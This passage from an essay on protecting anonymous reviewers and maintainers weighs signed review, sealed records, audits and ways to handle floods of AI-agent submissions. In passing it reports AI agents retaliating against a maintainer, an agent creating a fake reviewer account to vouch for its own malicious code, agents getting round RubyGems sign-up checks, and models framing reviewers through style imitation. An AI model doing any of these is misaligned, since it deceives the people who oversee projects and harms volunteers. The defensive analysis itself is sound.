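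People wrongly blamed for a review are likely to be the reviewer's colleagues. When Desai and colleagues made Fable 5.2 choose from ICML's list, it failed to name the right person for about 480 of the 2,000 reviews. About 320 of those came from people who were not on the list, so any name the model gave was wrong. Reviewers who keep their names off a public list protect themselves but may shift the blame to someone who stayed on it.

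An agent could name the wrong reviewer and cite true details about that person's research, which can make a false accusation look convincing. The researchers checked 5,414 factual claims that four models made while explaining their guesses about ICML reviewers, and web searches supported 96% of them. Yet across all the ICML reviews, the same models named the right reviewer only between 5% and 49% of the time.

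Someone could also frame a reviewer by imitating their writing style. Opus 5.5 wrote two comments in the style of each of 166 Reddit users whom it knew well and had already identified from real comments. When asked who had written the imitations, it named the imitated user at least once for 45% of the users. A project should therefore never treat a model's guess as proof, even in its own investigations of leaks or misconduct.

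When an agent names a supposed reviewer, the project should respond as it would to any attack on a member, without confirming or denying the guess. It should also warn everyone on its public list about this risk, including people who never review agents' submissions.

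## Holding anonymous and collective decisions to account

The protections that hide a decision-maker from attackers also hide that person from honest contributors. An anonymous reviewer might read less carefully, or reject a rival's work without admitting a conflict of interest. The contributor can't question that reviewer and may have no way to get a wrong rejection corrected. Some journal editors think these problems are serious enough that all reviewers should sign their reviews.

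### The case for signed review

The *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) began asking its reviewers to sign in 1999. Godlee (2002), a former editor at the journal, made a broad case for the practice in *Making Reviewers Visible*. Godlee first argues that it is fair for reviewers to put their names to their judgments because authors put their names to their work. Godlee also quotes Drummond Rennie, an editor at the medical journal *JAMA*, who held that peer review is ethically justifiable only if reviewers and authors are both hidden from each other or both named. Godlee thinks hiding both fails in practice, because reviewers in four trials correctly guessed the hidden author 23% to 42% of the time.

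Godlee also reports that authors who learned their reviewers' names spotted conflicts of interest that the reviewers had not declared and the editors could not have detected. This is the hardest argument to answer, because an author often knows better than any editor which rivals would gain from a rejection. But Godlee gives no figures for how often authors found such conflicts.

Signing may also make reviewers more polite. *Is open peer review the fairest system?*, an editor's essay in the BMJ, describes anonymous reviews so rude that the editor had to rewrite them before sending them to the author. Reviewers who sign can take public credit for their work, which matters to volunteer maintainers as well as to scientists.

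Godlee responded to fears of reprisals by saying that the BMJ's system for reporting problems had turned up no ruined careers or violence. This was reasonable reassurance in 2002, when the people who learned a reviewer's name were mostly scientists with reputations to protect, but it is less reassuring after the ICLR leak, when outsiders harassed reviewers and tried to bribe them within days of learning their names.

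The fairness argument also changes when the submitter is an AI agent. At matplotlib, the maintainer acted under his own name while the agent's operator was anonymous, the reverse of the inequality Rennie objected to. By Rennie's standard, an operator who stays anonymous has no claim to know who the reviewer was.

### What trials of signed review found

If anonymity made reviewers careless, signed reviews should be better. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review, found seven randomised trials of open review, most of which tested small changes to a medical journal's existing process.

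The BMJ ran one of the best-known trials of open peer review. In *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) invited two reviewers for each of 125 consecutive papers. They asked one, chosen at random, to agree to be named to the paper's authors, and promised the other anonymity. Two editors who did not know which reviewers had been promised anonymity then scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven points, such as whether it was constructive and whether it backed up its criticisms.

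The *British Journal of Psychiatry* ran a similar trial, published in 2000. Of the 322 reviewers it asked, 245 agreed to take part. Over 18 months, the journal randomly assigned each of their reviews to be signed or anonymous.

| Trial and measure | Signed | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| BMJ: invited reviewers who declined | 35% | 23% |
| BMJ: quality, out of 5 | 3.09 | 3.06 |
| Psychiatry: quality, out of 5 | 3.35 | 3.14 |
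| Psychiatry: courtesy, out of 5 | 4.51 | 4.27 |
| Psychiatry: hours spent | 2.05 | 1.65 |
| Psychiatry: reviewers who recommended rejection | 18% | 33% |

The difference in quality at the BMJ was negligible. The difference at the psychiatry journal was probably real, but it was only about half of the 0.4 points that both journals had decided in advance would matter to an editor. Signed reviews were more courteous, though most anonymous ones were polite too.

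These scores measure how thorough and helpful a review looks, so a polished review full of mistakes could still score well. In an earlier trial that Godlee describes, the organisers avoided this problem by putting eight deliberate errors into a paper and sending it to 221 reviewers. Those who had to sign their reviews found no more of the errors than those who did not. So the trials give little sign that anonymous reviewers take less care, at least when an editor knows who they are and reads what they write.

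Other evidence for signing is weaker. *The academic impact of Open Science*, a literature review, cites a finding that signed reviews at the publisher MDPI were 15% longer. But MDPI's reviewers choose whether to sign, and people who are proud of a review may be more willing to sign it. The psychiatry trial shows how much self-selection can matter. Reviews by those who had refused to take part scored only 2.78, well below the anonymous reviews by those who had agreed.

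Signing has a clearer effect on willingness to review. At the BMJ's rates, an editor who needs 100 reviews must send about 130 invitations if reviewers stay anonymous and about 154 if they must sign. A later BMJ trial told reviewers who were already signing that their reviews might appear on the web. *Open peer review* (2011), a summary from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE), reports no important effect on quality, but possibly fewer willing reviewers and more time spent on each review. Volunteer projects that are short of reviewers would be affected first, especially if they also have to warn reviewers that an agent may attack them.

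The most worrying result for a gatekeeper, in the last row of the table, is that psychiatry reviewers who knew the author would learn their name recommended rejection 45% less often. At the BMJ the difference was smaller, and chance could explain it. The psychiatry reviewers may have been fairer or afraid of offending someone. The trial can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody checked which papers deserved rejection. Either way, someone who wants bad work accepted would prefer reviewers who sign their reviews.

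Neither trial shows whether authors benefit from being able to question a reviewer, since they learned the reviewers' names only after the reviews were finished. In the BMJ trial, authors scored the reviews before hearing whether the journal would publish their paper. They gave an average score of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to those that recommended rejection, while the editors scored the two kinds about equally. A refused contributor's complaint that the review was poor is therefore weak evidence on its own, and someone without a stake in the result has to look at the case.

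### Why people take less care when they decide together

A person who decides alone, even anonymously, knows that the result depends on them, whereas each member of a group can assume that the others will settle the matter. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) tested how much this changes behaviour among 252 people in Bonn, mostly students.

In one experiment, each participant could take €10 and have a healthy young mouse killed, or take nothing and let it live. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have been killed, but participants learned this only afterwards. Of those who decided alone, 46.0% took the money. The others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, with eight mice at stake, and all eight mice were killed if at least one person took the money. In these groups, 58.6% of participants took it, including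 at least one in every group, so all the mice were killed.

A second experiment replaced the mice with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. Of the people deciding alone, 39.7% took the money, compared with 58.3% of those in groups. When they played again, the share in groups rose to about 71%, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed. In another version, group members chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. About a third took the money while the donation was still intact, and about 95% did once somebody had destroyed it.

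Falk and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model. Let *p* be a person's estimate of the chance that their own choice will decide the result, and let *c* be how much they mind the harm, measured in multiples of the €10. Taking the money is worth 1 − *c*. Turning it down prevents the harm only with probability *p*, so it is worth −(1 − *p*)*c*. The first is at least as good as the second when

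*c* ≤ 1/*p*

Someone who decides alone has a *p* of 1 and takes the money only if they mind the harm no more than they value €10. Someone who sees a 25% chance of making a difference takes it even if they mind the harm up to four times as much. The people who thought their choice was least likely to matter did take the money most often, but about 18% of those who were sure their choice would change nothing turned the money down.

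The model applies to a review panel, but the results don't transfer directly, because panel members are tempted to skip the reading rather than to take money, and a wrong refusal usually needs a majority. Suppose a careful reading would change one member's vote from wrong to right. On a panel of five that decides by majority, that vote matters only if the other four split two against two. If each of them is equally likely to refuse or accept, this happens 37.5% of the time. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, as with a submission that looks like a typical agent's, it happens about 5% of the time. In that case, reading carefully would be worthwhile only to a member who minded a wrong refusal about 20 times as much as the effort.

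Publishing the members' names may not solve this. Participants in the mouse experiment collected their money in sealed envelopes whether they had decided alone or in a group. Nobody else knew what they had chosen, so the difference came from sharing the decision.

A better solution is to let a single vote stop a refusal. A project can draw three reviewers by lot, have each judge the submission without seeing the others' votes, and refuse it only if all three agree. Any disagreement sends the case to the whole group. If each of the other two reviewers has a 90% chance of voting to refuse, the third reviewer's vote decides whether the panel refuses 81% of the time. Outsiders will know that all three voted to refuse, but if the panel is drawn from ten maintainers, the chance that any given maintainer took part is only 30%.

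### Judges without names in Peru and Colombia

Some courts have used anonymity to protect judges from far worse threats than a hostile blog post. From 1992 to 1997, Peru tried terrorism cases before "faceless" judges, whose identities were secret, because judges who feared revenge had often acquitted the accused. Colombia used faceless judges for more than nine years in cases against drug traffickers and guerrillas.

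Guim reports in *The Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* that anonymity led to more convictions in both Peru and Colombia but protected judges poorly. In Peru, armed groups such as Shining Path responded with more violence against judges and prosecutors in general, and people in the courts soon leaked the judges' identities to protect their own lives and jobs. In Colombia, judges were exceptionally lenient towards defendants powerful enough to obtain such leaks. Guim calls anonymity "a mere parchment barrier" unless everyone who knows the secret has a reason to keep it.

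The evidence for this is thin. For Peru, Guim cites one newspaper article from September 1992, when the system was months old, and for Colombia mainly one from 1991. But the reasoning is sound, and it also applies to committees. If an attacker threatens all five members of a panel, a member who voted to accept the work can escape the threat by naming those who refused it. Reviewers who judge separately and don't know who the others are can't name them. The three-person procedure has this advantage too, though the person who draws the lots still knows everything.

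Human rights bodies objected to the use of faceless judges because of its effect on defendants. In 1997 the UN Human Rights Committee found that Peru's system could not guarantee independent and impartial judges, and criticised Colombia's the same year. In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of four Chileans whom faceless military judges in Peru had sentenced for treason. It found that the defendants could not know who was judging them, and so could not assess the judges' competence. Defendants who don't know who the judge is also can't object that the judge is biased.

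A refused pull request is a much smaller matter, because a project can't imprison anyone and the contributor can publish the code elsewhere, so the project doesn't owe the contributor a trial. But a permanent ban or a public finding of misconduct can damage someone's career, and a person facing either should at least see the evidence and have a chance to answer it.

The contributor can also object to a biased judge without knowing who the judge is. Many journals let authors list people who should not review their paper. A project can do the same and have the person who draws the reviewers check the list. Each name should come with a reason, and the project should accept only two or three names, because a contributor who could exclude nine of ten reviewers would know who made the decision.

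### The xz backdoor

The xz affair is the best-known example of the danger of trusting people nobody can identify. XZ Utils is a set of free data compression tools included in most versions of Linux. For years one volunteer maintained it in his spare time. In 2021 a contributor using a pseudonym began sending useful changes. In 2022 several accounts unknown to the project complained on its mailing list that work was too slow and pressed the maintainer to share control. The maintainer, who was tired and had been open about his health problems, gradually gave the contributor the right to change the code and publish releases.

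In February and March 2024 the contributor published two releases containing a backdoor, which would have let its owner run commands on many Linux servers over the internet. The contributor had disguised parts of it as test files. Andres Freund, a programmer at Microsoft, found it in late March because logging in took about half a second longer than it should have. By then only a few test versions of Linux had included it. Nobody has publicly established who the contributor was.

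The pressure on the lone maintainer resembles that in AISI's July case, in which an agent created a false reviewer to vouch for its malicious code. A group would have been harder to wear down. But this contributor did honest work for more than two years, so a good record under a pseudonym does not prove good intentions. Wikipedia relies on such records when it chooses its administrators.

Reviewers need not publish their legal names, since a well-funded attacker can invent one. An anonymous maintainer who wrongly accepts a change can put every user in danger, whereas a wrong refusal deprives the project of that change and can be reversed later. A project can therefore hide who refuses submissions while requiring a second maintainer to approve every change and every release, and letting outsiders check that each release matches the public code.

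After the discovery, other developers could find and re-examine the contributor's changes because the contributor had made them all under one pseudonym. If a shared project account had merged everything, they would have had to review every maintainer's work. A project that hides its maintainers behind one account should therefore keep a permanent private record of who approved each merge, even if it deletes the records of refusals after a few months.

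### Does the judicial trilemma apply to a journal or code project?

In 2017 Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack described the conflict between protecting judges and holding them to account as a "judicial trilemma". They argued that an international court can have at most two of three qualities. Independence means that judges are free to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability means that somebody can punish poor performance, usually by refusing to reappoint a judge. Transparency means that outsiders can see how each judge voted.

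If judges served renewable terms and their votes were public, governments could see who ruled against them and remove that judge. The EU's Court of Justice gives up transparency to avoid this. Its judges serve renewable terms but never reveal their votes. The European Court of Human Rights publishes signed dissents but gives its judges a single term, so no government can punish a judge by blocking a second one. De Búrca's *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A. Pollack* describes how the United States blocked the reappointment of a member of the World Trade Organization's appeals body in 2016. The veto held him to account and compromised his independence.

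Several scholars doubt that the choice is so strict. De Búrca summarises an argument by Jennifer Hillman, a former member of the same appeals body, who asks whether anonymous dissents would make a court as transparent as signed ones. De Búrca would rank accountability in this sense below other qualities a court needs, such as competence and thorough reasoning. Guim adds that protecting judges individually can endanger the whole court. Ecuador gave its supreme court judges life tenure, and when one judge's actions angered the president, the president could not discipline that judge alone, which made him more willing to dismiss the entire court.

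For a journal or a code project, the severity of the trilemma depends on who learns the reviewers' names. It is severe for an international court because the same governments appear before the judges and decide whether to keep them. At a journal, the editor, not the author, appoints the reviewers and knows who wrote each review, so the editor can drop a careless reviewer without any author learning who it was. In Dunoff and Pollack's terms, the reviewer is accountable to the editor and independent of the author. Authors lose transparency about who reviewed their work, but they can still get the reasons for the decision.

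The trilemma returns when the people who submit work also have power over the reviewers. On some forums members elect the moderators, and a company that pays a maintainer's salary may also send code to that maintainer's project. If the votes on submissions are public, moderators and maintainers risk losing their jobs each time they refuse one. If the votes are secret, forum members can't tell which moderators to re-elect, and would need a summary of each moderator's work from someone they trust.

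Retaliation creates a similar problem even where contributors have no formal power. An agent that makes a volunteer miserable enough to quit has in effect dismissed them. Publishing reviewers' names therefore gives the power to dismiss them to anyone who can run an agent, including people reviewers should never have to answer to.

### What the EU requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is a useful model for holding decisions to account without naming who made them. A hosting service that removes or restricts a user's content because the content is illegal or breaks its terms must normally give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. Like the notices the Oversight Board recommends, the statement must cover the rule the content broke, the penalty, the part automation played and how to appeal. It must also give the facts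 behind the decision and the length of any restriction.

Online platforms, except small ones, must also give users at least six months to complain, free of charge. Qualified staff have to supervise the answers, so a platform can't leave complaints to software alone. A user who is still unhappy can take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, although that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

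None of these rules requires a platform to name the moderator. The only person a statement of reasons may have to identify is the one who reported the content, and only if strictly necessary. EU lawmakers evidently thought users need the reasons and a route of appeal more than the moderator's name.

The Act is written for services such as GitHub, so a volunteer who closes a pull request there probably has no duties under it. A project can still cover the same points in its standard closing text.

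### Sealing the record of who decided

Written reasons let a contributor check whether a refusal follows from the rule, but they can't reveal that the reviewer works for a competitor. For that, somebody has to be able to find out who decided. A sealed record makes this possible without telling the public. The reviewers should complete it before the project announces the decision, so that nobody can invent a better reason after a complaint. An invented example:

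> Case 118 was refused on 2 December 2026 under rule 3. R4, R7 and R9 decided, and each voted before seeing the other votes. The draw first picked R2, who stepped aside because the contributor is a former colleague. The evidence for refusal is that the date tests fail with the time zone set to London. This record is due for deletion on 2 March 2027 unless a complaint is open.

Each code stands for a reviewer on the identity list, which the record keepers store separately. The policy should state who may open a record and for what reasons, such as a complaint about a conflict of interest but not a contributor's curiosity. Two people should have to agree before anyone opens a record.

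A contributor may suspect that the project will alter the record once a complaint arrives. A cryptographic commitment can rule this out. A program adds a long random number to the record and calculates a hash of the two, which is a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters a single letter of the original. The project publishes the hash with the refusal and seals the record and the random number. Anyone who later opens the record can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one.

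Without the random number, an outsider who could guess the rest of the record could identify the reviewers by calculating the hash for each of the 120 ways to draw three reviewers from ten and seeing which one matched. Once the project deletes the record and the number, the published hash reveals nothing. The method proves only that nobody has changed the record since the refusal, so it would not catch reviewers who lied in the original.

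### Appeals and audits

An appeal corrects mistakes only to the extent that the second reviewer judges independently. Suppose reviewers wrongly refuse 10% of good submissions, and every wrongly refused contributor appeals. If the second reviewer has the same error rate but judges from scratch, 1% of good submissions remain refused. If the second reviewer copies the first decision half the time and judges from scratch otherwise, 5.5% remain refused. The second reviewer should therefore read the submission and reach a provisional view before reading the first reviewer's reasons or the contributor's complaint.

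Many people who get an unfair refusal will never appeal, perhaps because they think it isn't worth the trouble or assume the project won't listen. An audit can find these cases because it doesn't depend on complaints. Someone who took no part in the decisions draws a random sample and judges each one again.

The sample has to be large enough to find the problems the project is looking for, because a modest audit can easily miss a rare one. Suppose a project refuses 500 submissions a year and audits 50 of those refusals. If 50 of the 500 refusals were wrong, the chance that the audit finds none of them is less than 1%. If only ten were wrong, the chance is about 35%.

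A random audit is worse at finding one bad reviewer. If ten reviewers share the work equally, the audit covers about five refusals by each. A reviewer who gets one refusal in five wrong would still have a 31% chance of a clean result. The auditor should therefore combine the results of several audits under each reviewer's code, which can reveal a pattern without identifying the reviewer. Cases in which a reviewer has refused a competitor's work deserve closer checking than random sampling provides.

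The xz affair is a reason to audit accepted work as well. Complaints come from contributors whose work was refused, so they won't expose a malicious change that was accepted. If the project deletes its records of refusals after 90 days, it should audit every two months or so, while it can still see who decided.

### An outside ombudsman

All these checks fail if the people who run the project are the problem. An ombudsman, someone outside an organisation who investigates complaints about it, could help in that case. For a journal, this could be a retired editor from another publisher. Two small software projects could each lend the other a maintainer to serve as ombudsman for a few hours a month, as long as neither sends the other much code.

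The ombudsman needs the right to open sealed records, question reviewers in private and publish conclusions without names. For example, the ombudsman might report that a reviewer had an undeclared conflict of interest, that the project has sent the submission to new reviewers, and that the first reviewer no longer handles work from that company. This gives the contributor most of what Godlee wanted from signed review, except the chance to recognise a rival's name. The contributor can instead tell the ombudsman which rivals to look for.

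The ombudsman should not have the power to merge code or accept a paper, because an attacker would then have one obvious person to pressure. It is enough to require the project to reconsider the case and to explain publicly when it rejects a recommendation. An ombudsman who upholds a refusal can anger an agent's operator as much as the reviewer who issued it did, and so needs the same protections as the project's contributor contact.

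## Handling floods of submissions with shared review

Panels, appeals and audits all take reviewers' time, and a flood of submissions can use up all of it. The project then has to let work wait or give up some of its protections. A backlog grows whenever a week's submissions need more hours than the reviewers can give, so the project can calculate in advance whether this will happen.

### When a backlog grows

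Let *N* be the number of submissions a week, *m* the minutes each reviewer spends on one, *r* the number of reviewers per submission, and *H* the hours that all the reviewers together have each week. The backlog grows when

*N* × *m* × *r* / 60 > *H*

Suppose a project gets 300 submissions a week and each takes a reviewer 10 minutes. Having one person review each submission takes 50 hours a week, and having a panel of three review it takes 150. If the reviewers have 60 hours a week between them, they can keep up with single review, but with panels they clear only 120 submissions a week and the backlog grows by 180. After four weeks, 720 submissions are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait six weeks.

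The panel could review only the submissions that a quick check doesn't settle. Suppose one person spends a minute checking each submission against a published rule, and this settles 90% of them. The checks take 5 hours, and the panel needs 15 hours for the other 30 submissions. The total is 20 hours, a third of the reviewers' available time.

The saving depends mostly on what share of submissions the quick check can settle. With these figures, the project keeps up only if the check settles at least about 63%. If it settles half, the work takes 80 hours and the backlog grows again.

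A project also needs spare reviewing time, because submissions don't arrive evenly. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, the average wait is almost four times as long when reviewers are busy 95% of the time as when they are busy 83% of the time. In the example, single review already fills 83% of the available hours, so seven more hours of work a week would cause long delays.

### How large the floods are

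The flood at curl, the data-transfer program, is unusually well documented because its founder, Daniel Stenberg, often writes about it. Seven people handle curl's security reports, and Stenberg's colleagues on the team don't work on curl full time. In July 2025, Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four of them half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Curl was getting three or four reports a week that September, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). At those rates, the reports took the team about 5 to 48 hours a week.

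Most of the reports were worthless. On 31 January 2026, curl ended its bug bounty, which paid people for finding vulnerabilities, because Stenberg wanted to remove the incentive to invent reports. The programme had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, according to Chiang (2026) in *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*, a column on how open-source projects are restricting outside contributions.

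The invented reports nearly disappeared by spring, but the total number of reports kept rising. In May, *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026) put the rate at more than one a day, twice that of 2025. Stenberg's weekly email of 18 May 2026 describes a day when 18 arrived, as many as curl had received in two months two years earlier. Stenberg's weekly email of 24 October 2026 says that about ten a day had been arriving for several days. Handling a full week of reports at that rate would take between 105 and 840 hours, if each report still took as long as in July 2025.

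Few projects face floods like this. Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular projects for pull requests that maintainers had labeled or retitled as AI slop, and found them in only 76. Half of these projects had fewer than five, while Transformers, a library for running AI models, had 454. The monthly total rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed at about that level through July. These figures are minimums, because many maintainers close such requests without labeling them.

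Even a small flood of security reports can overwhelm volunteers. Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation told Axios that one report can take a maintainer two to eight hours, so a hundred arriving together could take 200 to 800 hours.

Conferences get far more submissions, but many also recruit reviewers from the people who submit. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 conference and had 18,054 reviewers, who wrote about four reviews each. A software project doesn't gain reviewers this way, because an agent that submits code doesn't bring a new maintainer with it.

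ICLR's organisers rejected 779 papers, or 4%, for breaking rules on procedure or content. Even a check that settles so few cases can save time when full review is slow. If a full review took 12 hours of work in total, such a check would save time as long as it took less than about 29 minutes per paper.

Wikipedia has also made it quicker to remove AI-generated articles. Deleting an article normally requires a week-long discussion. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to skip this discussion when an article plainly contains AI output that nobody checked, such as references to sources that don't exist or remarks addressed to a chatbot's user.

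Some floods are too fast for any kind of review. Kitts and colleagues count more than 2,000 packages that AI agents uploaded to RubyGems on 11 and 12 May 2026. Examining each for ten minutes would have taken over 330 hours. Suspending new sign-ups from 12 to 16 May gave the maintainers time to clean up, but the agents published five more packages later that month and 83 in June.

### When good submissions arrive in large numbers

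A quick check works well against worthless submissions, but in 2026 the reports curl received became accurate. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) argues that a project can't ignore a real vulnerability just because AI found it, since that would leave its users exposed. In his slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he adds that better reports take longer to assess, from hours to days each.

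A quick check can achieve little in this situation, as an email that curl received on 5 November shows. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that it listed 45 supposed vulnerabilities found by OSS Scanner, an Anthropic service that curl had asked to examine its code. The team confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was so wrong that following its advice would have created the vulnerability it described. The team had to examine all 45 to find the four it could dismiss.

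Curl has responded by sorting reports by severity. The team can quickly tell that over 90% fall below its two highest severity levels. Since 26 October it has wanted those reports in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only the serious ones private. Stenberg (2026) concedes in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw before curl releases a fix, but he hopes more people will share the work.

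A public tracker has another drawback for a project worried about retaliation, because it shows everyone who dismissed a report, while a private one shows only the reporter and the team. A project that copies curl should therefore let anyone help analyse a report, but the team should close it from the project account.

### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies to the example with 300 submissions a week, 10 minutes per reviewer and 60 available hours. A panel of three examines the submissions that remain after each remedy, except in the rows on appeals and single review. Most of the assumptions are invented, so a project should replace them with its own figures.

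| Remedy | Assumption | Hours a week | Whom it exposes | Cost to an honest newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The panel sees all 300 | 150 | The panel as a group | A wait that keeps growing |
| Quick check under a published rule | It settles 90% | 20 | Whoever does the check | A brief refusal in standard words |
| Automatic closing | A script closes half | 75 | No reviewer, but perhaps the script's author | A mistake that no person has looked at |
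| Approval unless someone objects | One member reviews, two glance at the result for a minute, and one case in ten goes to all three | 70 | The member who proposes the decision | A few extra days |
| Panel for appeals only | One member decides, and 11 of 270 refused contributors appeal | 56 | The member who decides first | One person's mistake stands unless the newcomer appeals |
| Cap on submissions | It removes 40% | 90 | The panel as a group | Little, unless they have many fixes ready |
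| Vouching by known contributors | 60 submissions find a sponsor | 30, plus the sponsors' time | Contributors who refuse to vouch | They have to find someone who trusts them |
| Closing to outsiders | Nobody outside can submit | 0 | Whoever announces the closure | They can't contribute |

A quick check, a panel for appeals, vouching and closure each keep the work within 60 hours on their own. The other measures can do so in combination. For example, if a cap reduces 300 submissions to 180 and a script closes half of those, the panel needs 45 hours to review the remaining 90.

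The number of appeals in the table assumes that submitters appeal 4.1% of the 270 refusals, the rate at which they protested in the study by Raskin and colleagues. If they appealed 10% instead, the total would rise to about 64 hours, slightly more than the reviewers have. An agent can write an appeal in seconds, which is another reason to allow only one per refusal.

**Automatic closing** needs a test that a script can apply without error. According to Chiang, curl's maintainers spend no time on a pull request until it has passed all 200 of the project's automated checks. This saves time without involving a reviewer, but newcomers are probably more likely than regulars to get stuck on an unfamiliar test.

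ICLR's search for invented references shows why other tests need a human to check the results. Its software also flagged real references, for example where authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English. Automatic rejection would have most affected researchers who cite work in other languages. ICLR had at least three people look at every flagged paper before it could be rejected, and let authors appeal.

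Some projects now use AI for much more than closing requests. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, had over 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests in late June. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes how its maintainers used agents to tackle the backlog. In such arrangements, agents typically reproduce a bug, write a fix and review it, and then a human merges it. Geerling (2026), in *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, objects that software that could cause harm shouldn't run on AI-written code that no human has reviewed. This is a good reason to keep a human in charge of merging, but a weaker reason to stop AI from sorting the queue, since a human can review a wrong refusal on appeal.

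**Approval unless someone objects** means that one member proposes a decision, which takes effect if nobody objects within, say, three days. This suits refusals but is dangerous for accepting code, because silence may only mean that everybody was busy, and a malicious change could get in without a second person reading it. The member who proposes a refusal does most of the work and could be singled out for retaliation, so proposals should stay in a private channel.

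**Caps** on open pull requests are easy to set up. Since 17 June 2026, GitHub (2026) has let projects limit how many an outsider can have open at once, not counting drafts. Curl lowered its limit to two in October and applies it whether or not contributors use AI, so reviewers don't have to guess who is an agent.

But a cap stops only accounts that submit a lot. The 1,786 pull requests that Raskin and colleagues collected came from 1,074 accounts. Limiting each account to one request ever would have removed at most 40% of them, the figure in the table, and a limit on open requests would have removed fewer. An agent can also open more accounts. At RubyGems, agents got around the email check on new sign-ups and created many accounts.

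Since 28 October, GitHub projects have also been able to automatically exempt people whose accounts are old enough or who have had enough pull requests merged. The pull request test is better, because an operator can pass the age test by registering accounts and waiting.

**Vouching** requires a newcomer to find a known contributor who will support the submission before anyone reviews it. GitHub's list of trusted contributors who may exceed the cap partly serves this purpose. The project has to decide who may vouch, because in the July incident an agent created a second account to vouch for its own code. Vouching also makes ordinary contributors gatekeepers, so an agent that needs a sponsor has a reason to write to dozens of them and may blame the one who refuses. A project can reduce this risk by having newcomers apply to a shared address, where any contributor can pick up a request and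 nobody has to refuse one.

**Closing to outsiders** saves the most time but is hardest on newcomers. Since February, GitHub has let projects restrict pull requests to their own members or turn them off. MacManus reports that the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue no longer accept pull requests from outsiders, and that their maintainers prefer to use their own agents. Since late June, projects have also been able to close their issue trackers to outsiders. Chiang thinks this is more worrying, because issues are the main way for people who don't write code to report problems.

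Chiang also argues that closing a project to outsiders stops the flood of submissions but doesn't ensure that its members can be trusted. The xz backdoor, for example, came from someone the project had already let in, so a closed project still needs a second approval for its members' changes.

A temporary closure is easier on everyone. Curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg (2026) announced the break about two weeks beforehand in *curl summer of bliss*. Bug reports and pull requests continued, and customers with paid support contracts could still report vulnerabilities. An unpaid researcher who found a serious flaw on 2 July would have had to wait a month to report it. The project expected reports to pile up, so it postponed its next release by two weeks to deal with them.

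Floods already seem to hurt newcomers. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) examined 294 projects and found that maintainers merged a smaller share of pull requests in 2025, and that the share fell further for people who contributed only once. One-time contributors may have sent worse work, or tired reviewers may have given them less of a chance. One practitioner quoted in the study said their project had stopped assigning issues, and another said theirs had blocked contributors for the first time in its ten-year history.

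Most of these remedies protect reviewers from overwork rather than from attack, and some leave a long public trail of refusals. In May, GitHub partly addressed this by letting projects archive closed pull requests, which hides them from the public but keeps a record for moderators (Mitchell, 2026, *GitHub adds moderation tools for open source maintainers*). An agent then has less material to search for signs of bias. Projects should archive only plain spam, though, because archiving also prevents honest contributors from checking past decisions for consistency.

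### Signs that shared review is failing

A panel can exist on paper long after it has stopped working. A short private log, which a script can compile every week, makes this visible. An invented example:

> This week 300 submissions arrived and we decided 285. The quick check settled 262, with a median wait of one day. The panel decided 23, with a median wait of 12 days, up from nine last week. Its oldest open case is 31 days old. Members gave reasons for 41 of their 69 votes. R4 took part in 19 of the 23 panel decisions.

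The log gives separate waits for the quick check and the panel because a combined median would hide delays at the panel. The quick check settled 262 of 285 cases, so the overall median would stay at about a day even if panel cases took months. The age of the oldest open case also matters because a median covers only finished cases. A panel that takes the easy cases first can have a short median wait while the hard ones never reach a decision.

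Twenty-eight of the 69 votes came without a reason, which may mean that members are agreeing without reading. The best evidence that overload leads reviewers to do this comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

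The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

He and colleagues found no increase in the share of changes that developers later undid, so lighter review caused no obvious harm. But the company's reviewers were checking colleagues' work, and the study couldn't measure slower damage such as code that becomes hard to maintain. A panel that refuses outsiders' work would also have less warning of its mistakes, because a good submission that it carelessly refuses usually disappears, while someone may notice and undo bad code that a reviewer carelessly accepts.

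A project can discourage careless votes by asking each panel member to name the evidence that decided their vote before seeing how the others voted. It can also occasionally give the panel a previously accepted submission without telling them. If all three members reject it within a minute, they are probably not reading the submissions.

The last line of the log shows that R4 took part in 19 of the 23 decisions, so one person may be doing the committee's work. If the project draws three of ten reviewers at random for each case, R4 should have taken part in about seven, and 19 is far too many to be chance. Perhaps R4 keeps stepping in when colleagues decline their turns.

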